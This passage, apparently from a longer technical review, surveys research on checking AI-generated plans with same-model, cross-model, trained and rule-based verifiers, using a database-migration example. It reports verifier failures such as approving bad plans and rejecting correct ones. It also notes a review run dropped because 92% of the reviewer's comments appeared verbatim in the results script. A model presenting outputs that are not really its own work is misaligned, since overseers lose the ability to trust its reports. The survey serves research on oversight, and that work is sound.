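Tsui's reasoning result and the persistent bias that Khullar and colleagues found come from different tasks, so they may not conflict. Tsui's models could fix an error while still working on the answer, whereas Khullar's had to grade work they had already finished. Checking a plan is closer to grading finished work.

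Tsui planted most of the errors. When mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their own work appeared in a user's message, the same models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest wherever they appeared. Afoud and Wu make a similar point about their pilot, in which the judges ran on the same model as the executor and were least reliable where the executor was also least reliable. A fresh context can remove the effect of position, but it can't fill gaps in the model's knowledge, though a different model or a program might.

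### Fresh reviews of code and documents

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared whole reviews instead of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 items in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each item, 150 in all. The same model reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

Song scored *precision*, the share of the reviewer's complaints that matched a planted error, and *recall*, the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), so a reviewer can't score well by complaining about everything. These are averages over the individual reviews:

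| What the reviewer saw | Session | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item only | Fresh | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | Same | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The original request and the item | Fresh | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | Same | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh review of the item alone beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew most of that claim in the corrected second version. In one run of the single self-review, 92% of the reviewer's comments appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. Song dropped the run because it was no longer possible to confirm that the model had produced those comments.

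The fresh review still beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference). Its lead over a single self-review was only 1.5 points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.26), and it came first in only one of the three runs.

Even the clearer result is harder to interpret because the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh ones. It may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared its comments with Korean descriptions of the errors and may have missed some valid English ones.

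The fresh reviewer that sees both the request and the item is the most relevant condition for a plan check, because a verifier has to know the task. That reviewer scored 3.3 points below the single self-review, though Song did not test the gap for significance. The study gives a reason not to ask the planner to review its plan twice in one conversation, but no reason to expect a fresh verifier to do better than a single review by the planner.

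The result doesn't show that hiding the task helps either. In a later experiment, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gave the same items to three other models with and without the original request. Hiding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 points for the two weaker reviewers and lowered it by 0.2 for the strongest, but Song did not test these differences either. A reader could also spot many of the planted errors without knowing the request. One program, for example, counted Saturdays as business days. Errors in plans, however, often depend on the task. If the shop's plan left out step 4, which copies the orders that arrive during the night, it would still work for a table that nobody was using.

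### Checking without the answer in view

A verifier in a fresh context still reads the planner's solution before forming its own view. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using eight open models on maths, science and common-sense questions. In the ordinary check, the model read its whole solution and judged it. In the alternative, it read the solution and wrote at most five questions about the facts and calculations behind it. Separate calls answered those questions without seeing the solution, and the model then judged the solution against the answers.

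Over all models, the alternative raised the share of wrong solutions that the check caught from 55% to 59%. The false rejection rate stayed at 11%. The small average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Wrong solutions caught: ordinary, alternative | Correct solutions accepted: ordinary, alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77%, 54% | 43%, 76% |
| Qwen 14B | 21%, 52% | 97%, 90% |
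| Qwen 32B | 43%, 46% | 95%, 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88%, 85% | 92%, 96% |

Qwen 14B had been accepting nearly everything, and hiding the solution made it much stricter. GPT-OSS 120B, the largest model in the study, already caught most errors, and the method made it slightly more lenient. A team with a strong verifier has little reason to expect a gain from this method alone, but could still use it for a few critical questions. For example, the shop's controller could ask a separate call, "Customers place orders while a table is being copied. What must happen before the shop switches to the copy?" If the answer mentions pausing orders and copying the ones placed in the meantime, the verifier can look for those steps in the plan.

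Samanta and colleagues also found that numbered steps make errors easier to locate. Models failed to give a usable location in 26.9% of attempts when they had to quote the faulty passage from an undivided solution, but in only 0.8% when they could name a step number. Accurate locations mattered because models were 2.7 times as likely to fix a solution if they restarted from before the first error. This supports naming faulty steps by number, as the shop's verifier does in its report.

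### Direct tests on plans

None of these experiments gave a model its own plan in all three positions. The closest test on plans comes from Google DeepMind's *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). The test used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a target arrangement. Every move has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

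Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a plan, then received the problem, the rules and the plan in a separate prompt. For each move, it had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held and write down the resulting arrangement. If it judged the plan wrong, the next planning call received the plan and the critique. Up to ten rounds of this raised the share of correct plans on puzzles with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 85.5%. A perfect checker in the same loop would have raised it to 91.5%.

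The researchers then removed parts of the checking prompt, one after another, on 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks:

| Checking prompt | Correct plans before checks | Correct plans after up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and three-part procedure for each move | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Procedure without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify every move | 55.2% | 64.0% |
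| Only a general request to evaluate the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

Bohnet and colleagues gave the checking call a separate prompt. A general request to check the plan raised the score by only 1.4 points, while detailed instructions raised it by almost 24. They didn't test a version in which the model checked the plan in its planning conversation, so they can't say how much the separate prompt contributed. But their results show that a fresh context helps very little if the verifier gets only a vague question.

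Most of the checker's remaining errors were accepting faulty plans. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved by more than 20 points, but all these models are old by late 2026. Blocksworld also has a complete rulebook. A database migration doesn't, but engineers can still write preconditions for its dangerous operations. For example, the switch to the new database could require that ordering is paused and that the new table holds every order. A verifier that tracked the tables step by step would stop the shop's faulty first plan at s2, where neither condition holds.

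The results on code may apply least to missing steps. In Song's experiment, reviewers found about 20% of missing features whether they worked in the original session or a fresh one. What the verifier is told to look for may matter more than whether it starts fresh. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on flawed chains of reasoning, some with a step left out. Models caught 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed error types. With either prompt, they wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, they caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains. The prompt made little difference to how often they caught contradictions and invented facts. Missing steps are among the most likely ways for the shop to lose orders, so its verifier should have a list of error types that includes omissions.

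### What a fresh call loses

People add requirements to a task while they discuss it. Suppose the shop's engineer later mentions that ordering can't pause for more than ten minutes, because the warehouse will run out of work. If the controller sends the verifier only the original task, the verifier may accept a plan that stops orders for 40 minutes. Some constraints never reach the conversation, so neither the planner nor a fresh verifier can recover them. In the interviews for *Waypoint*, one participant described constraints that existed only "in someone's head" and appeared in neither code nor documentation.

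The fresh call also lacks the reasons behind the planner's choices. The planner may have chosen batches of 5,000 rows because a test with larger batches blocked customers' orders. Without that test result, a verifier could reject the 24 batches as needlessly complicated and request a single copy instead. Missing reasons tend to cause false rejections, unlike missing constraints, which tend to cause false acceptances.

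Giving the verifier the planner's whole explanation is the wrong remedy, because a bad plan can come with a persuasive explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether explanations by seven models helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and those with more post-training were more accurate, but their explanations helped raters no more, and often helped less when the answer was wrong. The tests covered maths and factual questions, so they are only indirect evidence about plans. They still suggest separating facts that the verifier can check, such as the result of the batch test, from the planner's argument for the plan, such as its assurance that "every step is safe".

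*PreFlect* (2026) describes a working system that makes a similar selection. A separate call to the same model receives the task, the plan, the available tools and a summary of past actions. The summary supplies some history without the whole conversation, but whoever writes it decides what to leave out. For the shop, it would be safer to copy the user's messages and tool results in full and drop the planner's replies. The verifier's context would then look like this:

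| Material | Include? | Example from the order-table job |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages, word for word | Yes | Ordering can pause for at most ten minutes |
| Results from tools | Yes | The old table's columns and the batch test |
| The executor's tools and permissions | Yes | It can copy rows but can't change the old table |
| The numbered plan | Yes | Steps s1 to s6 with their completion tests |
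| Preconditions and error types | Yes | Before the switch, no order is missing |
| The planner's case for its plan | No | "This approach is safe because…" |
| Verdicts on earlier drafts | Usually no | "Plan 1 failed because…" |

It is harder to decide whether the verifier should see earlier verdicts. Song's worst results came from a reviewer that could see its first review, but a new verifier that sees none of the history may require the opposite of what the last one required. If the engineer has settled a disputed point, the controller can add the decision to the rules without including the argument that led to it.

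### Sending the objections back

The planner can keep its conversation when it revises the plan. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. Four mid-range models wrote short texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters. A program identified 85 drafts that broke a rule and, for each one, a correction that fixed it. The model that had written the draft rejected the correction 15.3% of the time, compared with 20.4% for a model from another company seeing the draft for the first time.

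The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups were different models, so some of it may reflect how strict each model is. The study also offered every author a correct fix, and accepting a fix is much easier than finding the fault. Still, the results don't suggest that a planner would be especially likely to reject a specific objection.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) reports similar evidence from an investment experiment. OpenAI's o4-mini chose one of two company divisions for research funding and later divided another $20 million between them. It gave an average of $4.65 million to a division that had done badly if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Clear evidence of failure was enough to make the model abandon its own decision. A plan that hasn't been executed has produced no such evidence,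 so the verifier has to supply a precise objection instead.

The outcome changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They increased their commitment in 99.2% of runs when they were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge. This result comes from one older model in an invented business case, but it is a reason to pass the verifier's objections to the planner as data rather than have the two negotiate a verdict.

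Each revised plan should go to a new verifier call. In *PreFlect*, the call that finds a critical error also rewrites the plan in the same conversation. That saves a step, but self-attribution bias could then affect any further check in that conversation, because the checker wrote the new plan. Samanta and colleagues found that models became much worse at recognising correct answers in later rounds. Part of this decline comes from selection, because a correct answer reaches a later round only if an earlier check has rejected it or a revision has just produced it.

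Before relying on any of this, the shop should test its verifier on its own planner's plans, in the format it will use at night. Khullar and colleagues warn that testing on work from another source can hide self-attribution bias, as happened with the AUROC of 0.99 for another model's patches. Suppose the engineer tests a same-conversation check on a colleague's plans and finds that a score of 7 out of 10 separates good plans from bad. If the planner then gives its own faulty plans an 8, they would pass.

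## Choosing the model or program that checks the plan

The shop's engineer can give the plan to the model that wrote it, to a different model, to a small model trained only to check plans, or to a program that applies fixed rules. These checkers miss different faults. A language model may account for orders that arrive overnight, but it may also approve a bad plan because every step reads well. A program applies its rules every time, but it catches only the faults those rules cover.

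### Two models check each other's plans

In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) varied the planner and the verifier separately. Their test suite, AgentCARD, measures an agent's accuracy and cost when different models fill its roles. They tested plan checks on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which an agent must choose suitable tools and recover from failed calls. In the main comparison, MiniMax-M2.7, a cheap model, executed every plan, and they tried GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each as planner and as verifier.

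The verifier received the task, the list of tools and the plan in a fresh context, and reviewed the plan on three axes:

- **Completeness:** does every part of the request have at least one step?
- **Executability:** does each step name a real tool and give it usable arguments?
- **Step dependencies:** do earlier steps produce the outputs that later steps need?

The verifier was prompted to approve by default and to object only to a specific defect that a different plan would fix, not to style or a lack of exhaustive checks. After an objection, the planner revised the plan, at most twice. Approving by default guards against needless objections, such as those from the judge that rejected every plan in Afoud and Wu's pilot.

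| Planner | No check | Checked by the same model | Checked by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 75.3% |

Checking by GPT-5.4 improved GLM-5.1's plans by 13.9 points, but checking by GLM-5.1 made GPT-5.4's plans 5.1 points worse. The unchecked scores have a margin of error of two to three points. Jiang and colleagues give no margins for the checked scores, but if those margins are similar, the 13.9-point gain is secure and the differences of three to five points are less certain.

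The best combination was also cheap, at 3.9 cents a task. Using GPT-5.4's plans unchecked cost 4.2 cents, and having GPT-5.4 check them too cost 7.0 cents without improving accuracy. When GLM-5.1 was the checker, the cost was 5.0 cents for GPT-5.4's plans and 4.3 cents for its own. GLM-5.1's plans may have cost less with the stronger verifier because better plans saved the executor some work, and execution usually costs about ten times as much as planning on this benchmark.

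Jiang and colleagues also had one model fill all three roles:

| Model in every role | Without a verifier | With a verifier | Cost with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 68.7% | 12.6 cents |
| GLM-5.1 | 72.4% | 71.6% | 7.5 cents |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68.5% | 72.4% | 2.9 cents |

Only MiniMax-M2.7 did better with a self-check, by 3.9 points. An extra call to the same model therefore doesn't reliably improve results, even when the verifier gets a fresh context and a specific checklist.

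The experiment doesn't show why GLM-5.1 lowered GPT-5.4's score. GLM-5.1 may have rejected good plans, or its feedback may have led GPT-5.4 to spoil plans that needed only a small repair. Jiang and colleagues report the share of tasks completed but not how often each verifier was right.

Their prompt would also need changes for the shop. The faulty first plan switches to the new table before the copy. Every step names a usable command and has the table it needs, so a verifier that applied the three axes literally might approve the plan. The prompt should also have the verifier check what state each step leaves the shop in.

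### Must the verifier be the better planner?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it could plan better than the planner. The MCP-Atlas results fit this rule. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor, GPT-5.4 was the better planner by 10.5 points, and it was the only verifier that made a large difference. But the evidence for the rule comes mainly from two models checking each other's plans on one benchmark.

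The second benchmark, FinanceBench, consists of questions about financial documents. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the planner and GLM-5.1 as the executor, adding Qwen3.5-27B as the verifier raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7%, while the cost stayed at five or six cents a task. Jiang and colleagues present this as the same pattern, but they don't report how well Qwen3.5-27B plans for GLM-5.1, so the result can't test the rule. In the nearest comparison, where Qwen3.5-27B was the executor, its own plans scored 57.3% and MiniMax-M2.7's scored 48.0%. This is encouraging for the rule, but it comes from a different combination of models.

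That difference matters because the better planner can change with the executor. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.4's plans beat GLM-5.1's when MiniMax-M2.7 carried them out, but with Claude Opus 4.6 as the executor, GLM-5.1's plans scored 79.1% and GPT-5.4's scored 35.4%. A team that chose its verifier from a general ranking of models could easily choose the wrong one, so it needs to compare the candidates as planners for the executor it will use.

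If the comparison shows that the verifier is the better planner, the team could let it plan. On MCP-Atlas, that would have given up only 3.4 of the 13.9 points. The verifier may already have been doing some of the planning, because its objections included what GLM-5.1 should change.

The rule also can't apply to every kind of checker. A script that rejects any switch before a row count would catch the fault in the shop's first plan, even though it can't write a migration plan. For judges, the rule is a sensible starting point, and a clearly weaker model shouldn't overrule a stronger one unless the pair has been tested first. Newer models have appeared since these tests in spring 2026, so the rankings are out of date.

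### The dispute over self-critique

In 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether a model could check its own work. Some thought it could, because checking an answer should be easier than finding one, as it is for a sudoku. Early results from Reflexion and Self-Refine seemed to support this view, although in Reflexion's household tasks a hand-written rule decided when to try again.

Huang and colleagues reported the opposite in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). According to Bohnet and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 and Llama 2 scored lower on school mathematics and common-sense questions after reviewing their answers. The models sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones or kept their original errors. Scores fell less for stronger models. Jiang and colleagues cite this result as their reason for telling the verifier to approve by default.

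In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) disputes the argument that language models should find checking a plan easier than producing one. Checking a sudoku is easier than solving it for a program that follows the rules, because checking takes less computation. Kambhampati argues that a language model does neither computation but reconstructs a likely answer from what it has read, so an easier problem gives it no particular advantage. As evidence, he cites tests in which his group disguised the names of actions and objects in planning puzzles. Ordinary planning programs still solved the puzzles easily, but GPT-4's score fell sharply.

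Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, then measured GPT-4 as a checker. They used four tasks for which a program can determine the right verdict:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours linked points so that no two neighbours match.
- Blocksworld is the block-moving puzzle from the previous section.
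- Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with disguised names.

GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it. If the judge objected, GPT-4 received the criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In the comparison condition, the judge was a *sound* checker, a program that never passes an invalid answer.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 as checker | Sound program as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
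| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

The program's scores are for the version in which it named the first error. GPT-4's errors as a checker explain much of the pattern:

| Task | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
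| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

A checker that often rejects correct answers can produce worse results than having no checker. When GPT-4 checked its own answers in graph colouring, it rejected nearly every correct one, tried again and ended with a worse one when it ran out of rounds. Its criticisms cited links that weren't in the graph. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out correctly that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

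Blocksworld was the exception, with a gain of 15 points. It was also the task most like ordinary planning, and GPT-4 had moderate rates of both accepting bad plans and rejecting good ones. So even this sceptical study doesn't show that self-critique always makes plans worse.

Stechly and colleagues also varied how much feedback the sound program gave GPT-4. They concluded that the detail of the feedback mattered little, because GPT-4 often did about as well by answering the same question repeatedly until the program found a correct answer. With 15 attempts and no feedback, it solved 28% of the Game of 24, 40% of graph colouring and 9% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. But in Blocksworld it solved 68% this way, 60% when told only that its last plan was wrong, and 87% when told the first mistaken action. For planning, then, identifying the specific error seems worthwhile.

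### LLM-Modulo and the external checker

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned this criticism into a design called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes plans and outside critics test them. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible, the timing works and resources suffice. Soft critics, which may be language models, check matters such as style and the user's preferences. A controller combines the objections and sends them to the planner. The plan can go ahead only when every hard critic accepts it.

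For the puzzles, the hard critic was VAL, a program that follows a plan action by action. VAL needs a *domain model*, a formal list of the available actions with the preconditions and effects of each. It rejects a plan if any action's preconditions don't hold when its turn comes, or if the final state doesn't meet the goal. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a language model solved 82% of Blocksworld puzzles and 70% of Logistics puzzles, which involve moving packages by truck and plane. The model solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld puzzles, because it rarely proposed a valid plan and a checker like VAL can't produce one itself.

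Most real jobs don't come with a domain model. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model draft one and a human expert correct it, once for each domain. They also tested the design on travel planning, where language models helped write the critics that check rules such as the budget. After ten rounds, the success rate was about six times the baseline, though GPT-3.5 Turbo's baseline was 0.7%.

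Here, "sound" means only that an approved plan is valid under the domain model. Suppose the shop's model specifies that the copy command transfers every row. VAL could then approve a plan that uses the command correctly. If the real command skips rows with malformed dates, the shop will lose orders even though the plan is valid. The plan therefore still needs the final comparison of the two tables, however good the checker is.

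### A later success for self-critique

The strongest reply to the sceptics is the Google DeepMind study by Bohnet and colleagues, in which the model checked each move against Blocksworld's rules. Its scores also rose on other planning problems:

| Problem | First plan | After self-critique | With a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder version | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
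| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder version | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

In Mini-Grid, a robot crosses rooms and collects keys. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually got most of the benefit of a perfect checker by checking its own plans. Gemma 2, a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld.

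The Mystery Blocksworld result contrasts with GPT-4's fall from 4% to zero. But Bohnet and colleagues also used a different model, 16 worked examples in the planning prompt and a formal notation, so the difference can't be attributed to better checking instructions alone. The errors also differed. GPT-4 rejected almost every correct plan for the disguised puzzles, while in Bohnet's analysis of ordinary Blocksworld, false rejections were very rare and false acceptances were the main problem.

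Voting removed some of those false acceptances. On 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks, accuracy reached 79.7% with a single check per round, 84.5% with two checks, and 84.6% with a vote among five. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two checks, both had to approve the plan. Two checks used about twice as many model calls as one. Requiring two approvals is an easy rule to implement for an irreversible step such as the shop's switch, but it should help less when both checks make the same mistake, as two calls to one model may well do.

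*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) examines the theoretical limits of plan checking by transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It uses C-RASP, a simple formal language for describing computations that transformers can learn. For a fixed set of objects, the paper proves that C-RASP can express a full plan check in any domain where actions never undo a fact, but can't express one for some standard planning domains. A migration includes actions that undo facts, such as reopening orders after a pause, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. But the theorem concerns plans of unlimited length, and it doesn't predict how well a model would check the shop's six steps.

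Together, the experiments show that models can check plans under some conditions. Self-critique worked best where the problem had explicit rules and the prompt made the model apply them to every action. A program can also check a plan against explicit rules, so the practical case for using a model is strongest where the rules are incomplete or exist only in ordinary language.

### Judges for household robots

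Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested judges on such informal rules. The recordings they used, of people operating a household agent, contained unnecessary actions, contradictions and omissions. A judge read the goal and the list of actions, marked any action to remove and described any that was missing. A planner then applied the corrections, and the judge read the new list. The loop ended when the judge found nothing more to correct or after five rounds.

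The recordings covered 15 types of task and 1,408 actions, and people marked the true errors by hand. Recall is again the share of errors found, and precision the share of objections that were justified:

| Judge | Recall and precision, one pass | Recall and precision, in a loop with itself as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80%, 93% | 88%, 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68%, 100% | 68%, 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74%, 90% | 89%, 99% |
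| Llama 4 Scout | 74%, 85% | 75%, 89% |

Hariharan and colleagues report up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but no single judge achieved both. With DeepSeek-R1 as the planner, GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall and 80% precision. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision as a judge but never found more than 68% of the errors. In choosing between them for the shop, high recall matters more than avoiding some unnecessary objections, because a false rejection takes up a few minutes in the afternoon and a false acceptance could lose orders.

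The choice of judge affected the scores much more than the choice of planner. Recall varied by at most six points when the planner changed, but could vary by more than 20 when the judge changed. The planners in this study only applied corrections to sequences that people had produced, so the result doesn't show how well a model judges its own plans.

In 96.5% of cases, the loop ended within three rounds because the judge stopped objecting. The plan could still contain errors, since a judge that misses one in the first round may also miss it in the second and third.

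The judges were good at catching local contradictions, such as turning off a microwave that nobody had turned on. They had more trouble connecting distant steps, and missed inefficiencies in which someone picked up an object long before using it. They also flagged useful repetition as a mistake. In one recording, a person put a plate on the dining table, then did the same with a second plate. The judge was given only the words "pick up plate" and "place on dining table" twice, and marked the second pick-up for removal.

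The shop's plan also has a step that looks redundant. Step 3 copies orders, and step 4 copies orders again because new ones have arrived. A judge could flag step 4, and a planner that removed it could lose some of the night's orders. The plan should state the reason in the step itself, for example "copy orders placed since step 3 began".

A simple rule-based program found only 22% of the errors in this test, with 71% precision. The language models had a clear advantage on judgments that are hard to express as rules, such as whether a remote control is relevant to making dinner.

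### A verifier trained on damaged plans

A team with many similar plans can train a checker on them. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *GNNVerifier* for plans that combine software tools, focusing on faults in the connections between steps. In their example, a plan produces a poster and a chart, then sends each image to the tool meant for the other. Each step looks fine on its own and both files are images, so a judge that reads one step at a time is likely to approve the plan.

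GNNVerifier represents the plan as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow for each dependency. A graph neural network, a model that passes information along the arrows, then scores the whole plan. It also estimates the risk that each step uses the wrong tool and the risk that each arrow skips something necessary.

Training such a model requires bad plans with the faults marked, which are scarce. Hao and colleagues made their own by damaging good ones. They replaced a tool with a similar one, deleted steps from the middle of a sequence, or merged several steps into one vague step. Each change carried a penalty, and the target score for the whole plan was:

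y = exp(−c / τ)

Here c is the total penalty and τ is a constant that sets how quickly the score falls. An undamaged plan has c = 0 and a target of 1. Because the program made the damage, it could also label the faulty steps and connections.

When the trained verifier gives a new plan a low score, a language model may replace the tool at a risky step or insert a step into a risky connection. The program keeps the revision only if its score is higher. Hao and colleagues tested this on four sets of 500 requests, each with 3,000 more for training and validation. These are the results with GPT-4o as the planner:

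| Type of task | Original plan | GPT-4o revises without guidance | GNNVerifier guides the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models (HuggingFace) | 34.2% | 31.2% | 43.8% |
| Multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 58.6% |
| Everyday services (DailyLife) | 72.8% | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| Larger tool set (UltraTool) | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.8% |

Unguided self-revision lowered accuracy in all four sets, and also did so with two other planning methods. This fits Bohnet's study, where a general request to evaluate the plan barely helped. But accuracy here means an exact match with a reference plan. Nobody executed the plans, so a revision that replaced one working plan with another would count as a failure.

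The connections were important to GNNVerifier's success. When Hao and colleagues replaced its network with one that ignored them, accuracy on the HuggingFace tasks fell to 33.0%, slightly below the score with no verifier. On UltraTool, however, a much simpler method scored 42.4%, nearly as high as the full system. It checked each connection against the tools' specifications and used GPT-4o to fix the invalid ones. This method is worth trying before collecting thousands of plans.

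GNNVerifier would be a poor choice for the shop. Its training examples contained wrong tools and missing steps, but not correct steps in the wrong order, which is the main fault in the shop's first plan. Its permitted edits can't reorder steps either. It also learns which sequences of tools are common, so it may flag a sound plan for an unusual job. The shop is moving only one table, so it doesn't have the data that would make GNNVerifier useful to a company running thousands of similar workflows.

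### Rules that follow the state of the job

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) checked household robot plans with about 250 lines of ordinary Python. The program keeps a short record of where the robot is, what it has located, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. It checks each action's preconditions against this record. For example, the robot can't pick up an object before locating it or put one into a closed cupboard. If the preconditions hold, the program updates the record and moves to the next action. Otherwise, it stops and returns a reason from a fixed list. A typical check takes 0.008 milliseconds and uses no model call.

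The shop's engineer could write similar rules for the migration:

| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Back up the old table | Nothing | A backup exists |
| Create the new table | Nothing | The new table exists |
| Copy the batches | A backup and the new table exist | The old orders are in both tables |
| Pause ordering | Nothing | No new orders can arrive |
| Copy late orders | The batches are complete and ordering is paused | The late orders are in both tables |
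| Compare the tables | The late orders are in both tables | The comparison is complete |
| Switch databases | Ordering is paused and the comparison is complete | The new table is live |
| Reopen ordering | Nothing | New orders can arrive, and any earlier comparison is void |

The program would stop the shop's first plan at s2, and it would also reject a plan that left out the late orders.

The last entry in the table shows how easily a rule can be incomplete. Suppose the engineer forgot that reopening ordering voids any earlier comparison. A plan could then pause ordering, compare the tables, reopen ordering for an hour, pause it again and switch. Every check would pass, but the new table would be missing the orders from that hour.

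The shop's program should also test the final state, as VAL does, because an empty plan would pass a check of preconditions alone. It should confirm that the new table is live, ordering is open, and no order is missing.

Bui and colleagues' results show the same limit. Their gate made plans more orderly but no better at achieving the user's goal. Across four models and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 actions with unmet preconditions. For a planner with no other safeguards, it raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. The gains for more structured planners were smaller and not statistically significant. In a separate test with 305 tasks in another simulated home, the gate raised the share of executable plans by 3.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 1.5 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

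It also didn't stop planners from inventing objects. On a harder set of tasks, about half the steps in SAGE's plans named something that wasn't on the list of visible objects. A plan to find a mug and then pick it up satisfies the rule about locating objects first, even if the room has no mug. The shop's equivalent is a plan that refers to a column the old table doesn't have, so the program should also check every name in the plan against the database.

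Engineers may not have to write every rule by hand. Bui and colleagues recovered 14 of 16 rules automatically from records of which actions had succeeded and which had failed. This works in a simulator, where failures do no harm, but the shop can't lose real orders to learn the rule about late ones. It could, however, rehearse the migration on a copy of the database.

### Which checker catches which fault

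For the shop, the four options would probably divide the likely faults like this:

| Fault in the plan | Same or different language model | Trained graph verifier | Program with state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch comes before the copy | Likely to catch it if the prompt requires a check of every step | Unlikely, unless its training included wrong orderings | Catches it |
| No step copies the late orders | May catch it, especially with omissions on its list | May catch it if its training plans included that step | Catches it if the engineer wrote the rule |
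| The plan pauses ordering for 40 minutes when the limit is ten | Can catch it if it has the limit and realistic timings | Unlikely | Catches it only if the rules include times |
| The job has a danger that nobody listed | Sometimes catches it | Unlikely | Can't catch it |
| Row 70,001 has a malformed date | Can't know from the plan | Can't know from the plan | Can't know from the plan |

The shop should start with the program, because the shop's most dangerous operations are few and their preconditions are easy to state. It should then add a language model to look for problems the rules don't cover. A model other than the planner's is better if it has done at least as well on similar jobs, because it may not share the planner's gaps in knowledge. If the only other model available is weaker, using the planner's model in a fresh context is safer.

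The controller should block any plan that fails a rule, even if the language model approves it, as in LLM-Modulo. If the language model objects to a plan, the controller should send it back for revision. If the objection identifies a real danger, the engineer can add a rule for it before the next migration.

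## Working out whether a plan check is worth its cost

A plan check adds at least one model call, and every rejection adds another draft, but fewer bad plans reach the executor. How many fewer depends on how good the planner's drafts are and how often the verifier accepts bad plans or rejects good ones. The shop's engineer can estimate all of this before the migration.

### How a check changes the share of good plans

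Let p be the share of the planner's drafts that are good. Let a be the chance that the verifier accepts a good plan, and b the chance that it accepts a bad one. The false acceptance rate is then b, and the false rejection rate is 1 − a. With illustrative values of p = 0.7, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, 100 drafts would divide like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 70 good plans | 63 | 7 |
| 30 bad plans | 9 | 21 |

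The verifier accepts 72 plans, of which 63 are good, so the share of good plans rises from 0.7 to 63/72 = 0.875. In general, the share among accepted plans is:

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose the controller discards each rejected plan and requests a new one until the verifier accepts one. If the drafts are independent, every round has the same probabilities, so the accepted plan is good with probability q. Each draft passes with probability pa + (1 − p)b, so the mean number of drafts is 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b), or 1.39 here.

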